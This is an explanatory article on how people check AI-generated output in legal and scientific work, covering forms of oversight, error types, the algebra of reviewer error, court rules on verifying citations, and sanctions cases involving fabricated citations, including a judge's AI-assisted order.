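# Human Review of AI Outputs in Legal and Scientific Decisions

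## What human review of AI output involves

Human review of AI output means that a person checks what an AI tool has produced, either before anyone relies on it or soon enough afterwards to correct it. Lawyers use such tools to find legal authorities and draft briefs, officials use them to sort applications and evidence, and scientists use them to screen literature, format references and analyse data. Many of these tools are language models, which generate text by predicting likely continuations and produce false statements as fluently as true ones. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, describes human review as the most commonly proposed safeguard for AI in high-stakes settings.

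In January 2026 a senior partner at a Delaware law firm signed and filed a brief he had revised with a generative AI tool. Five days later the opposing side pointed out fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and statements of law that the cited cases did not contain. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026), Vice Chancellor Lori Will recorded his admission that he had not verified the citations, which he blamed on a paralegal's review. She wrote that a lawyer's signature "is not a procedural formality; it is a certification to the tribunal." The Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026) reports that a later ruling fined the partner, that he chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and that he had delegated the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal.

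The scientific case involved a more modest task, formatting references. Two researchers in Israel published a commentary on the ageing brain in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in September 2025. They had given Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, the identification numbers of the papers they wanted to cite and asked it to turn them into formatted references. As in the legal case, they put their names to the work without looking up the references. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026), a Chinese-language article on retractions, reports that most of the dozen or so references matched nothing in public databases and that the journal retracted the commentary in July 2026.

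### Approval, supervision and audit

In a human-in-the-loop system, a person must approve, correct or reject an AI output before it takes effect. The term is also used more loosely, partly because it has several origins. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to aviation, where the person prevents unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions, and to machine learning, where people's responses also train the model.

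In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) classify human review by whether an output takes effect if the person does nothing. If it does not, the arrangement is human-in-the-loop. If it does, the arrangement is human-on-the-loop, or supervision, and the person can stop or change a process that otherwise runs by itself. A system that acts once an official approves may look almost the same on a screen as one that acts unless an official objects within an hour, but only the second acts if the official does not respond.

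In an audit, a reviewer reads logs or closed files after the decisions have taken effect, usually every week or every quarter. The reviewer changes how the system will behave from then on, but the earlier decisions stand unless somebody reopens them. Baum and Laux distinguish auditing from control in advance by whether the output has already taken effect, however long the review takes. Reading a log an hour after the letters have gone out is therefore an audit, while reviewing a batch of decisions that has been held for a week is control in advance.

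Each arrangement for human review has a weakness. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), approving every output is the strongest and slowest arrangement, and it degrades into rubber-stamping as volume grows. Supervision depends on vigilance, which declines over time. Review of aggregate performance can handle any volume but detects harm to an individual late. Volume was a problem even in a small design exercise reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025). Experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check the grades an AI system had given to 82 test answers, which is less than 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every grade and found the approach ineffective and frustrating. The workshops had only four groups of three people and collected impressions, so they are evidence about how the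 work feels, not about accuracy.

Requiring human sign-off does not guarantee that anyone examines the output. Under Baum and Laux's definition, a mandatory sign-off counts as human-in-the-loop however routine it has become. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, therefore distinguishes ceremonial review, which is formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which a reviewer with access to sources and clear criteria questions the evidence and reasoning. The Delaware brief could not have reached the court without the partner's signature, but that signature was ceremonial as a check on the cited authorities.

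### Verification and validation

Verification is checking that a particular output is correct, as when a lawyer finds a cited case and reads it. Validation is showing with test data that a tool, together with its reviewers, is accurate enough for a stated use. For example, a firm could run the tool on 500 questions with known answers, have its staff review the results as they normally would, and compare the remaining errors with a limit it set beforehand. Verifying one output does not show that the tool is accurate enough, and a validated tool can still produce a wrong output.

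A tool can do well enough on test data and still get individual outputs wrong. A team led from Columbia University's School of Nursing built an automated check for fabricated (or "hallucinated") citations, which refer to a case, paper or quotation that does not exist. Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026) reports that two experts reviewed a random sample of 400 references the tool had flagged and confirmed 85.8% of them as fabricated. That may well be accurate enough for estimating how common the problem is across a whole literature, since a researcher can allow for a known rate of mistaken flags. But an editor who wants to accuse a named author has to verify the specific reference, because the experts did not confirm about one flag in seven.

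An unreliable process can also produce correct results. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Ave.*, a trademark suit in New York, 14 of the 60 cases cited in one AI-assisted brief did not exist, according to The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). Someone who checked one citation at random had a 77% chance of finding a real case, but would have been badly wrong to trust the process behind it.

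### The errors a reviewer faces

Invented sources are the best-known error in AI output and the easiest to define. In a ruling reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026), Magistrate Judge Gabriel Gorenstein counted a citation as fabricated only if nobody could find the case by name, or if the place cited held something unrelated to the point. He excluded real cases cited with a wrong page number or name, since human typists make those mistakes too. Invented sources seldom look wrong. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that the false references in the biomedical papers the Columbia team audited fitted the paper's topic, followed the correct format, credited real researchers and had plausible years. Experience is therefore of little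 help in spotting them. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who keeps a database of such filings, points out in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that no lawyer knows all past cases, so the only way to learn whether one exists is to check.

A database search can confirm that a cited source exists, but only reading the source will show whether it supports the claim. The corrected Delaware brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a real 2002 decision, for the idea that fiduciaries almost always have financial stakes aligned with the entities they serve. Will found no such idea in the decision, which concerns the use of corporate funds for personal benefit. Counsel had removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but left the invented law in place.

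A tool can introduce errors when it copies values from a document. It may take a dose from the neighbouring row of a table, drop a minus sign, or add a zero to a contract price. The result has the right form and often a believable size, so the reviewer has to compare it with the original. The PNAS references began as a copying task of this kind. Each identification number belongs to one record in PubMed, the American index of biomedical literature, so each had one right answer that the authors could have looked up.

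Reviewers also have to catch faulty reasoning from true premises. Suppose a tool reports that a drug lowers blood pressure, that people with lower blood pressure have fewer strokes, and that the drug therefore prevents strokes. Good sources may support both premises, but the conclusion needs a trial that neither source describes. Checking the citations won't reveal this gap, so the reviewer has to test the inference herself, which takes knowledge of the field. The policing paper describes a more general difficulty, which is that a reviewer using a narrow tool only has to judge whether a result makes sense in its wider context, but when a general-purpose model does the analysis, the reviewer has to assess the analysis itself.

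Omissions are the hardest errors to see. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat monitoring as signal detection, in which the overseer looks for cues that something is wrong and intervenes when enough of them accumulate. The other errors all leave at least one cue on the page, such as a case name to look up, a number to compare or a "therefore" to question. But a page with an omission can be true in every sentence. If a tool condenses a 400-page medical file into 20 statements and drops the one abnormal scan, the reviewer can trace all 20 statements to the file, find each of them accurate and approve the summary. To discover the missing scan, she would have to go through the file, which is the work the summary was meant to save her.

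Tests of tools can have the same blind spot. A sample of flagged references shows how many flags were mistaken, but not how many fabricated references the tool missed. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* argues that meaningful oversight takes up the time that automation was meant to free. This argument is nearly impossible to rebut for omissions, but it is weaker for citations, which usually take much less time to look up than to find.

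### When review removes errors and when it adds them

Reviewers also make mistakes of their own. Gaube and colleagues note that oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies and biases, and a little algebra shows when this matters. Let *e* be the error rate, the share of outputs that are wrong before anyone reviews them. Let *c* be the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer detects and corrects. A false alarm is a correct output that the reviewer wrongly rejects or changes, and *f* is the share of correct outputs that meet this fate. The wrong outputs that slip through make up *e*(1 − *c*) of the total, and the correct outputs that the reviewer spoils make up (1 − *e*)*f*. Together they give the residual error, the share of outputs that are wrong after review:

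residual error = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

For example, a reviewer of 1,000 outputs might catch 60% of the errors and introduce errors into 2% of the correct outputs. These rates are illustrative and don't come from a study.

| Error rate before review | Wrong before review | Missed by the reviewer | Introduced by the reviewer | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 18 | 58 |
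| 5% | 50 | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| 1% | 10 | 4 | about 20 | about 24 |

When 5% of outputs are wrong, review is worthwhile, though it reduces errors by less than a 60% catch rate might suggest. When only 1% are wrong, the same reviewer, working equally well, more than doubles the number of wrong outputs, because every 1,000 outputs include only 10 errors she could catch and 990 correct outputs she could make wrong.

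The break-even point is the error rate at which the reviewer removes as many errors as she adds, or *ec* = (1 − *e*)*f*. Solving for *e* gives *f*/(*c* + *f*), which here is 0.02/0.62, or about 3.2%. Below that rate, her review adds more errors than it removes. Telling her to be more suspicious may not help, because suspicion tends to raise both *f* and *c*, and the break-even point depends on their ratio.

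This result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that every false alarm creates a new error. That is right when the reviewer chooses between two answers, such as relevant and irrelevant, and changes the correct one. If she only sends a sound paragraph back for a second look, the false alarm takes time but adds no error. The second assumption is that all errors do equal harm. Suppose a missed error does ten times as much harm as one the reviewer introduces. The condition becomes 10*ec* = (1 − *e*)*f*, and the break-even rate falls to about 0.33%, so even a tool with a 1% error rate is worth reviewing. Deciding whether a review is worthwhile therefore requires some judgment of how much harm each kind of mistake does, and to whom.

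### What makes a decision high-stakes

For review purposes, a decision is high-stakes if a wrong output could cause harm that is serious, hard to reverse, or borne by someone who cannot check the work. These conditions often occur together. In *Flycatcher*, the lawyer never personally checked his citations, and the court entered default judgment against his client. Patients are even less able to check the work. Maxim Topaz, who led the Columbia audit, says in Business Standard's *Audit finds 3,000 biomedical papers with fake citations amid AI surge* that a clinician or guideline writer "has no way of knowing" that the evidence does not exist.

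How reversible a mistake is depends a good deal on who else reads the document. The opposing side had every reason to read the Delaware brief closely, and the errors came to light within a week. The PNAS commentary had no such reader and stood for nine months.

These differences affect the choice between approval, supervision and audit. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends combining the three according to the stakes, with a person approving each decision that exceeds a certain value or affects a vulnerable group. An audit may be enough for a misfiled document that someone can refile, but it comes too late for an asylum seeker whom officials have already deported because of a mistranslated interview.

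## What lawyers and expert witnesses must check before filing

A false citation can do harm as soon as a judge relies on it, so lawyers are expected to check a document before filing it, and the person who signs it is legally responsible for the check. Courts have largely settled what the signer must do about citations, but the duty is less clear for contract summaries, witness statements and expert reports.

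### Rule 11 and the duty to read

In US federal civil cases, the duty to check a filing comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Anyone who presents a paper to the court, whether a lawyer or a litigant without one, certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it, and that its factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will after further investigation. They must base both certifications on an inquiry that is "reasonable under the circumstances".

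In *Park v. Kim* (2024), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, required lawyers, at a minimum, to "read, and thereby confirm the existence and validity of" the authorities they rely on. In October 2026, Judge Margo Brodie applied this standard in *Mercante v. Tarzia*, a defamation case in Brooklyn, to a lawyer who had used an AI tool to find cases and cited them in a filing without checking them. She reasoned that an invented opinion is not existing law and so cannot support any argument, according to *When Using AI Isn't An Excuse* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

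The reading must cover every authority in the document and be finished before filing, because the certification takes effect at filing and a later correction does not undo it. The National Law Review (2026) also describes the duty as non-delegable. A paralegal may look up the cases, but the lawyer who signs is accountable for the result, as the partner in charge of the Delaware brief was.

Reading a cited case catches errors that a search for its name would miss. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an analysis by LawDistrict, a legal-documents company, of 3,609 errors in court filings. About 53% were citations to cases that do not exist, 26% misrepresented real cases, and 20% were false quotations. A lawyer who confirmed only that each case existed would have missed nearly half of the errors. The true proportion may well be higher, because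 the analysis includes only errors that somebody noticed, and an invented case is easier to notice than a misrepresented one.

Even a working link in a legal database is weak evidence that a cited case is real. In 2023, a judge attached an invented opinion to his ruling in *Mata v. Avianca*, the first well-known case of this kind. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, then added the fake opinion's full text and hyperlinked its citations. They removed the text within days, but both have since occasionally linked a fake case to a real one with the same citation. A lawyer who clicks the link and reads a few lines will see the mismatch.

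### Competence, candour and supervision

Lawyers also owe professional duties, which each state sets, mostly following rules drafted by the American Bar Association (ABA), the national lawyers' organisation. In *Mercante*, Brodie treated unchecked AI use as a failure of competence, the skill and care owed to a client. She also connected the Rule 11 certification with candour, the duty not to knowingly make a false statement of fact or law to a court.

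A lawyer who sincerely believes an invented case is real has not "knowingly" made a false statement by citing it, though she may still have been incompetent and may have breached Rule 11. Her position changes once someone points out the error. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (June 2026), the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, told lawyers who discover an error to "immediately alert the court and opposing counsel of the error and disclose its source" (quoted by Vaquill, 2026, a legal-data company that has collected such orders).

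Supervision is the responsibility of those who run a firm or direct other people's work. Under ABA Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, managing lawyers must establish clear policies on which uses of generative AI the firm permits. The Delaware case showed that having a policy does not ensure that anyone checks the output.

### How much verification the ABA asks for

Opinion 512 is the ABA's main guidance on generative AI. It is advisory, since state courts and bar authorities, not the ABA, discipline lawyers. Its central standard is an "appropriate degree of independent verification" of a tool's output, which depends on the tool and the task. The ABA did not quantify this, so each lawyer has to judge how much verification is enough.

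Two passages would allow lighter checking. In one, the ABA suggested that a tool may need less independent verification if it is designed for legal practice or used for a discrete task such as generating ideas, particularly if the lawyer's past experience gives her reason to rely on it. The other concerns a lawyer who has to summarise many long contracts. If she tests the tool on a smaller set and finds the summaries accurate, she may not need to review the whole collection by hand.

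Mississippi's state bar copied the passage about law-specific tools into its own opinion and added the advice to "trust but verify". National Law Review's *The American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI* (2026) criticizes both bodies and argues that lawyers should instead treat every output as unverified until they have confirmed it. It mainly objects to the idea that lawyers can check less once they have experience with a tool, because vendors keep changing their models and settings. The ABA itself called these tools "a rapidly moving target" and cited a Stanford study that found leading legal research tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time.

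A lawyer who has checked 30 citations from a tool and found them all genuine still cannot rule out a serious problem. A tool that invented one citation in 20 would produce such a run about a fifth of the time (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21). Even if the tool invented only one citation in 100, independently each time, a brief with 60 citations would have a 45% chance of containing at least one fake. And if she never checked the earlier citations, her remembering no fabrications is almost no evidence that the tool is reliable.

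Buying a specialist product does not remove the problem. Vaquill found 117 American cases involving lawyers in which the record named the tool, and in roughly 30 to 40 of those, the tool was a product sold to lawyers. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), where counsel had used Westlaw's CoCounsel, the Sixth Circuit warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". These counts can't show whether specialist tools are safer than ordinary chatbots, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with each.

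There is still a good case for a sliding scale. If a lawyer asks a chatbot for possible lines of argument, a bad suggestion does little harm, since she has to research any argument before using it. It also would not make sense to read 5,000 routine leases in full to check summaries that a client wants only for a rough inventory. The critical article accepts this much and would allow tests on a subset to support sorting and first-pass review if they are recent, use the same tool and settings, and draw on the documents actually at issue. The ABA's example omits those conditions and does not mention what a missed clause would cost. Missing a change-of-control clause in a merger could cost the client far more than a full review.

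The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether a familiar or specialised tool is a reason to check less. This question hardly arises for court filings, because Opinion 512 is advisory and cannot lower the standard in *Park v. Kim*, which requires lawyers to read every authority, whatever tool found it. The opinion has more practical effect on advice letters and contract reviews. Often no opposing lawyer is looking for mistakes in those documents, which is a reason for caution in using the opinion's permission to check less.

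### What courts punish

The lawyer in *Flycatcher v. Affable Ave.* searched the internet for cases and put his brief through three rounds of AI review, but he never checked the citations himself, and 14 of the 60 cases did not exist. When Judge Katherine Polk Failla ordered him to explain, his response contained another false citation. While that matter was pending, he submitted a proposed reply brief with another invented case. According to the National Law Review, he admitted that he could have used proper research tools through a bar library.

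In February 2026 Failla struck the defendant's submissions and entered default judgment, so the client lost without a decision on the merits. Because she was acting on her own initiative, she had to find bad faith to impose sanctions. It was enough that the lawyer knew his method would very probably produce false citations and used it anyway, even if he didn't know the cases were fake. Lawyers call this conscious avoidance. She added that even on his own account he would have violated Rule 11, because he had submitted cases without reading them. A violation is easier to establish than the bad faith needed for this kind of sanction.

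A Louisiana lawyer also used AI to correct errors made by AI. The Straits Times reports that his law clerk found fabricated quotations in a first draft, so he asked the chatbot Claude to correct the errors and filed the result without reviewing it. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. found seven quotations that were invented or misrepresented, fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

In *Mercante*, by contrast, Brodie found a clear violation but imposed no sanction. A magistrate judge had chosen to warn the lawyer, and Brodie could overturn that choice only if it was clearly wrong or contrary to law. She stressed that she did not approve of the lawyer's conduct and that the magistrate judge could well have punished it, so the outcome reflects the limits on her review more than leniency about invented cases.

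In *Dec v. Mullin*, which the Seventh Circuit decided in March 2026, a lawyer's brief contained two invented cases and a false quotation. He denied at the hearing that he had used AI, then wrote to the court that he had copied the passage from another brief, which nobody could find. Greenberg Traurig's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel’s Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) reports that the judges only admonished him, because the errors were unintentional, he was contrite, and the fake authorities supported a legal standard that neither side disputed. His explanation did not excuse him, since lawyers have to check citations they copy from other briefs as carefully as those generated by AI.

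What a lawyer does after the error comes to light also affects the penalty. Vaquill's collection and the *Mata* entry in Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, include these examples:

| Case | Conduct after the error | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* (New York, 2023) | Stood by the cases and supplied copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also invented | $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm |
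| *People v. Crabill* (Colorado, 2023) | Found the problem before a hearing, did not tell the court, and falsely blamed an intern | Suspension for a year and a day, with 90 days served |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (Oregon, 2025) | Deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law they had supported | $110,204.38, the largest sum recorded against an American lawyer |
| *Fletcher v. Experian* (Fifth Circuit, 2026) | Was not forthcoming and did not accept responsibility | $2,500 |
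| *Lnu v. Blanche* (Ninth Circuit, 2026) | Filed a motion to correct without disclosing the use of AI | $2,500 for each lawyer and a six-month suspension from practice before the court |

In *Fletcher* and *Lnu*, the judges wrote that the lawyers might have received lighter sanctions if they had been more candid. But the cases also differ in other ways, such as the number of fakes, so the table cannot show how much candour reduces sanctions. Judges on the same court also disagree about when to impose them. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a bankruptcy appeal in the Seventh Circuit in which the majority only reminded counsel to "exercise care and diligence", while Judge Hamilton, dissenting, would have imposed sanctions. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports a case at the severe end, in which each attorney had to pay $15,000.

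Most lawyers in the record paid much less or nothing. Of 587 American entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found a dollar figure above $1 in 158, with a median of $3,000. It found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587. Some of the sums are fee awards rather than fines.

### Co-counsel and opposing counsel

Several lawyers often put their names on one filing, though not all of them wrote it. A lawyer from another state usually needs local counsel, a lawyer admitted to that court, who may see the filing only shortly before the deadline. In November 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had violated rules of professional conduct over a brief with AI-generated authorities. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge issued $3,000 sanctions against two of them. The local lawyer, who had received the filing at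 the last minute but took responsibility for its errors, was not fined. He was still found to have violated the rules, so local counsel would be wise to insist on enough time to read the authorities.

The other side's lawyers also have an interest in checking. In *Dec*, the judges wrote that opposing counsel's failure to catch the errors also gave them pause, though "to a lesser degree". They did not create a formal duty to audit an opponent's brief. The following month, in the New York bankruptcy case *In re Prince Global Holdings*, opposing counsel spotted invented citations and alerted the party that had filed them, which then reported the errors to the court.

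Failla went further in October 2026, when she ordered the lawyer in *Flycatcher* to pay $38,877.59 to the attorney who had exposed his citations. That attorney had asked for $43,086.59. Failla accepted the hourly rate of $575 and found the hours generally reasonable, including time spent investigating the misconduct, but she cut the fees by 10%, largely because the lawyer practised alone and had limited means. Such an award gives opponents a reason to check citations, but only if they have the time and money to do so.

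### Rules that require a separate certificate

Some courts require more than the ordinary signature. In the Northern District of Texas, a party that uses generative AI to prepare a brief must disclose this on the first page. A Pennsylvania magistrate judge, José Arteaga, also requires lawyers to name the tool, identify the passages it generated and certify that they have verified every citation. The Fifth Circuit considered but declined to adopt a rule for its whole region. According to eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026), the proposal would have required each filer to certify either that no generative AI was used or that a human had checked the generated text for accuracy.

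Florida has adopted a broader rule. In late May 2026, its Supreme Court amended the state's court rules to require filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", UNC Law Library reports. Unlike a disclosure requirement, this rule doesn't depend on a lawyer knowing that she used AI, which is becoming harder to know as software companies build it into ordinary programs. Disclosure also doesn't show the judge whether anyone checked the result. Florida's rule applies to the citations themselves, so it would cover those in *Dec*, which came from another brief.

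A certificate may not make careless lawyers more careful, since they already certify their filings under Rule 11. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn (2025) suggested that every court might need to require lawyers to declare that they understand how fallible AI tools are. She also predicted that some lawyers would sign the declaration and file an AI-tainted brief anyway.

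### England and Wales

English lawyers have no equivalent of Rule 11, but their professional codes forbid them to mislead the court or make arguments that are not properly arguable. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), Dame Victoria Sharp explained how those duties apply to fictitious authorities and said that a court can respond to a breach by publicly admonishing the lawyer, making a costs order against them, striking out the case or referring them to their regulator. In the most serious cases, the court can begin contempt proceedings or refer the matter to the police.

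The Civil Justice Council, a statutory body that advises on the civil courts, then considered whether new rules were needed. Its interim report of February 2026, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, proposed no further rule for statements of case, which set out each side's claim or defence, or for skeleton arguments, which outline the legal submissions, as long as the document names the lawyer who takes professional responsibility for it. The working group feared that a declaration about AI would raise more questions for the court and add to delays. In New South Wales, anyone who prepares written submissions must verify in the document itself that every citation exists, is accurate and is relevant.

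The Council proposed stricter treatment for witness statements that a party will use at trial. The lawyer would declare that AI had not generated the content, including by altering, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing the evidence. AI transcription would still be allowed. Checking a statement for accuracy is not enough, because it is supposed to be in the witness's own words. If she said "I think he was angry" and a tool wrote "he was visibly furious", she might agree and sign, but the judge would then be assessing the tool's choice of words. A lawyer can do the same damage by hand. The Council also recognised that AI-drafted statements could mislead if nobody has to keep a record of the original interview, and a declaration alone would not create that record.

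None of this is a rule yet. In mid-November 2026, the Civil Justice Council's project page, *Use of AI in preparing court documents*, still listed only the interim report.

### What expert witnesses must check

The Council proposed that expert witnesses disclose their use of AI rather than be barred from using it, since expert evidence may properly include AI-generated material, such as an analysis of a large set of documents. Experts would explain every use of AI beyond administrative tasks such as transcription, and identify the tools. One reason for the proposal is *Kohls v. Ellison*, a Minnesota case decided in January 2025, in which an expert drafted his report with AI and accidentally gave the court false information. The Council also cites a 2025 survey of 525 experts by the training company Bond Solon, which found that a fifth had used AI in their work as expert witnesses.

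Disclosure allows the other side to ask better questions, but the expert still has to verify the report. She should open every source she cites and confirm that it supports her point, as a lawyer does with cases. She also has to test the reasoning, because the instructing lawyer and the judge usually lack the knowledge to do it. The Council warned that naming the tool may also lead readers to think that responsibility for the content has shifted from the person to the software.

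The lawyer who files the report has a narrower job than the expert. He can confirm that the references exist and ask the expert whether she used AI, for which parts, and how she checked those parts. These questions are a sensible part of the reasonable inquiry Rule 11 requires into the facts he presents. He can seldom judge whether a statistical model suits the data, so he depends on the expert's check and on the opposing expert.

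### How many cases courts have found

Charlotin's database, the usual source for the scale of the problem, listed 1,522 cases worldwide at the end of May 2026. By 10 October it listed 2,184, according to Vaquill, which downloaded the data two days later. Of the 1,492 American cases in that total, 885 (59%) involved self-represented litigants and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. The proportions have hardly changed since October 2025, when Pfefferkorn found 160 American cases involving self-represented litigants and 114 involving lawyers.

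The database covers decisions in which a court or tribunal discussed AI use more than in passing and found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. Charlotin also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, but he leaves out mere allegations of invented content. He does not try to track every fake citation, and the database also omits errors that nobody noticed, that a judge ignored, or that the parties corrected quietly. Many of the 2,184 entries record only a warning, so the total is not a count of sanctions. It also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were sound.

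Pfefferkorn found that 90% of the law firms in her sample were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. She suggests that such firms may have less time and fewer staff for checking, but they also make up much of the American legal profession. Without knowing how many filings each kind of firm makes with AI, we cannot tell whether small firms make errors more often, or by how much.

The trend is also uncertain. Legal Reader reports 574 American cases in the first half of 2026, already more than the 526 in all of 2025, and LawDistrict projected 1,200 to 1,300 for the full year. But *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports research showing that cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. These figures are compatible if the number of cases peaked early in the year. Contributors may take months to find and submit a decision,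 so later additions could reduce the apparent fall.

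## What judges and officials must check before deciding

Judges have to check the drafts that they and their staff prepare with AI, because an error in a court order takes effect when the court issues it. The parties have to obey the order until the judge corrects it or a higher court sets it aside, whereas an opponent and a judge can both catch a lawyer's false citation before it affects anyone. Judges also decide whether AI output is reliable enough to count as evidence, and officials see a computer's score when they decide on benefits and permits.

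### Checking the court's own drafts

In *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, teachers, students, parents and organisations challenged a Mississippi law of April 2025 that bars public schools and universities from requiring diversity training or running diversity, equity and inclusion programmes. On 20 July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal trial judge in Jackson, issued a temporary restraining order, which briefly blocks a law until the judge can hold a fuller hearing.

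Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, lists the order's errors. It named 11 plaintiffs who had never joined the case, including the Mississippi Library Association, and two defendants whom nobody had sued. It quoted the law as banning "race or sex stereotyping" and "critical race theory", phrases that are not in the law. It stated, with no evidence in the record, that three universities had cancelled programmes because of the law. It also cited written declarations from four people who, the appeals judges later wrote, "may not even exist".

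Looking up the case citations would have exposed none of these errors. A reviewer would have had to compare the names with the complaint, the quotations with the statute and the factual claims with the evidence the parties had filed.

Mississippi's lawyers reported the errors two days later. On 23 July the court took the order off the public docket, the official list of filings in a case, and replaced it with a corrected version still dated 20 July. On 1 August Wingate blamed "clerical errors" and refused to explain further or to post the two versions together, according to ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*. Later that month he issued a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law until the judge decides the case, and incorporated the corrected order into it.

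He gave a fuller account in October 2025, after Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to him. In a letter to the head of the federal courts' Administrative Office, Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity as a "foundational drafting assistant" to synthesise public information from the docket. According to him, the court then docketed this early draft by mistake, before the usual review and citation checking. He said that by "clerical" he had meant that his staff failed to confirm certain information, not that the core legal reasoning was wrong. He had withdrawn the original from public view because he feared that people, including litigants without lawyers, would cite it.

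Wingate also said that a second law clerk now independently reviews every draft before it reaches him, and that staff print every cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final draft. The printouts are a good safeguard against invented cases, but they would not have exposed the invented plaintiffs or declarations. The second clerk could catch those by comparing the draft with the case file, but Wingate did not mention that step.

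The corrected order, by then part of the injunction, still cited an invented case. This became known when the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, heard the state's appeal at the end of August 2026. The invented case was *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, which the order cited as a decision of another federal appeals court. The citation had remained in the order for 13 months, ten of them after Wingate described his new checks. If a draft contains an invented party, every other statement in it is suspect, so rewriting the order from the record is safer than deleting only the reported errors.

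### Why the appeals court reassigned the case

Before the hearing, the Fifth Circuit judges told the lawyers to be ready to discuss whether another judge should take over the case, "especially in light of the use of AI by the district court" (MyJoyOnline, *US appeals court considers reassigning case from judge over AI use*). Judge Jerry Smith asked counsel whether anyone could be confident that the invented material "didn't infect" the district judge's "ultimate reasoning" (Legaltech Monitor, *Serious matter 5th Circuit weighs reassignment after judge used AI*, 2026).

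On 22 October 2026 the three-judge panel vacated the injunction and sent the case back to a different judge. The Fifth Circuit rarely does this, and it has two tests for deciding when to. One has three factors:

- whether the judge would have substantial difficulty setting aside views or findings that proved to be wrong
- whether a new judge would help preserve the appearance of justice
- whether that benefit outweighs the cost of repeating work.

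The other test is whether an objective observer might question the impartiality of the proceedings. The panel found that the case met both.

Smith's reasoning on the first factor, reproduced in Legal 500's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026), was mainly about the correction. Wingate had cut the invented "facts" without explaining why the order should still stand. Smith added that a judge embarrassed in this way would be tempted to prove that his first view had been right. This reasoning means that a judge who calls such errors clerical still has to decide again without the false facts if they supported the order, or explain why he included them if they did not.

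The ruling does not establish that using AI is enough to have a judge replaced. The panel also held that Wingate had misread the law and had accepted the plaintiffs' claims "with barely a glance at the arguments of the defendants", and it might have vacated the injunction for those reasons alone. Judge Catharina Haynes joined only the final paragraph, which ordered the reassignment, so only two of the three judges endorsed the harsher criticism. Her concurrence, reproduced in Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026), shows that she wanted the next judge to look more fully at the law.

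The panel could compare the corrected order with the original because Mississippi's lawyers had attached a copy of the original to one of their filings. Arrington reports that the judges said in a footnote that they were "lucky" to have it. Wingate's concern that people might cite a faulty order was legitimate, but a court can address it by marking the order as withdrawn and leaving it on the docket, where an appeals court can compare the versions.

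The failure harmed both sides. Mississippi could not enforce parts of its law for more than a year because of an order based partly on fabrications, and the plaintiffs lost their protection and have to argue their case again before a new judge. Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs had several weeks to ask for a rehearing, and that the law would take effect seven days after that deadline passed or the court refused.

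### Other courts, and the guidance they have

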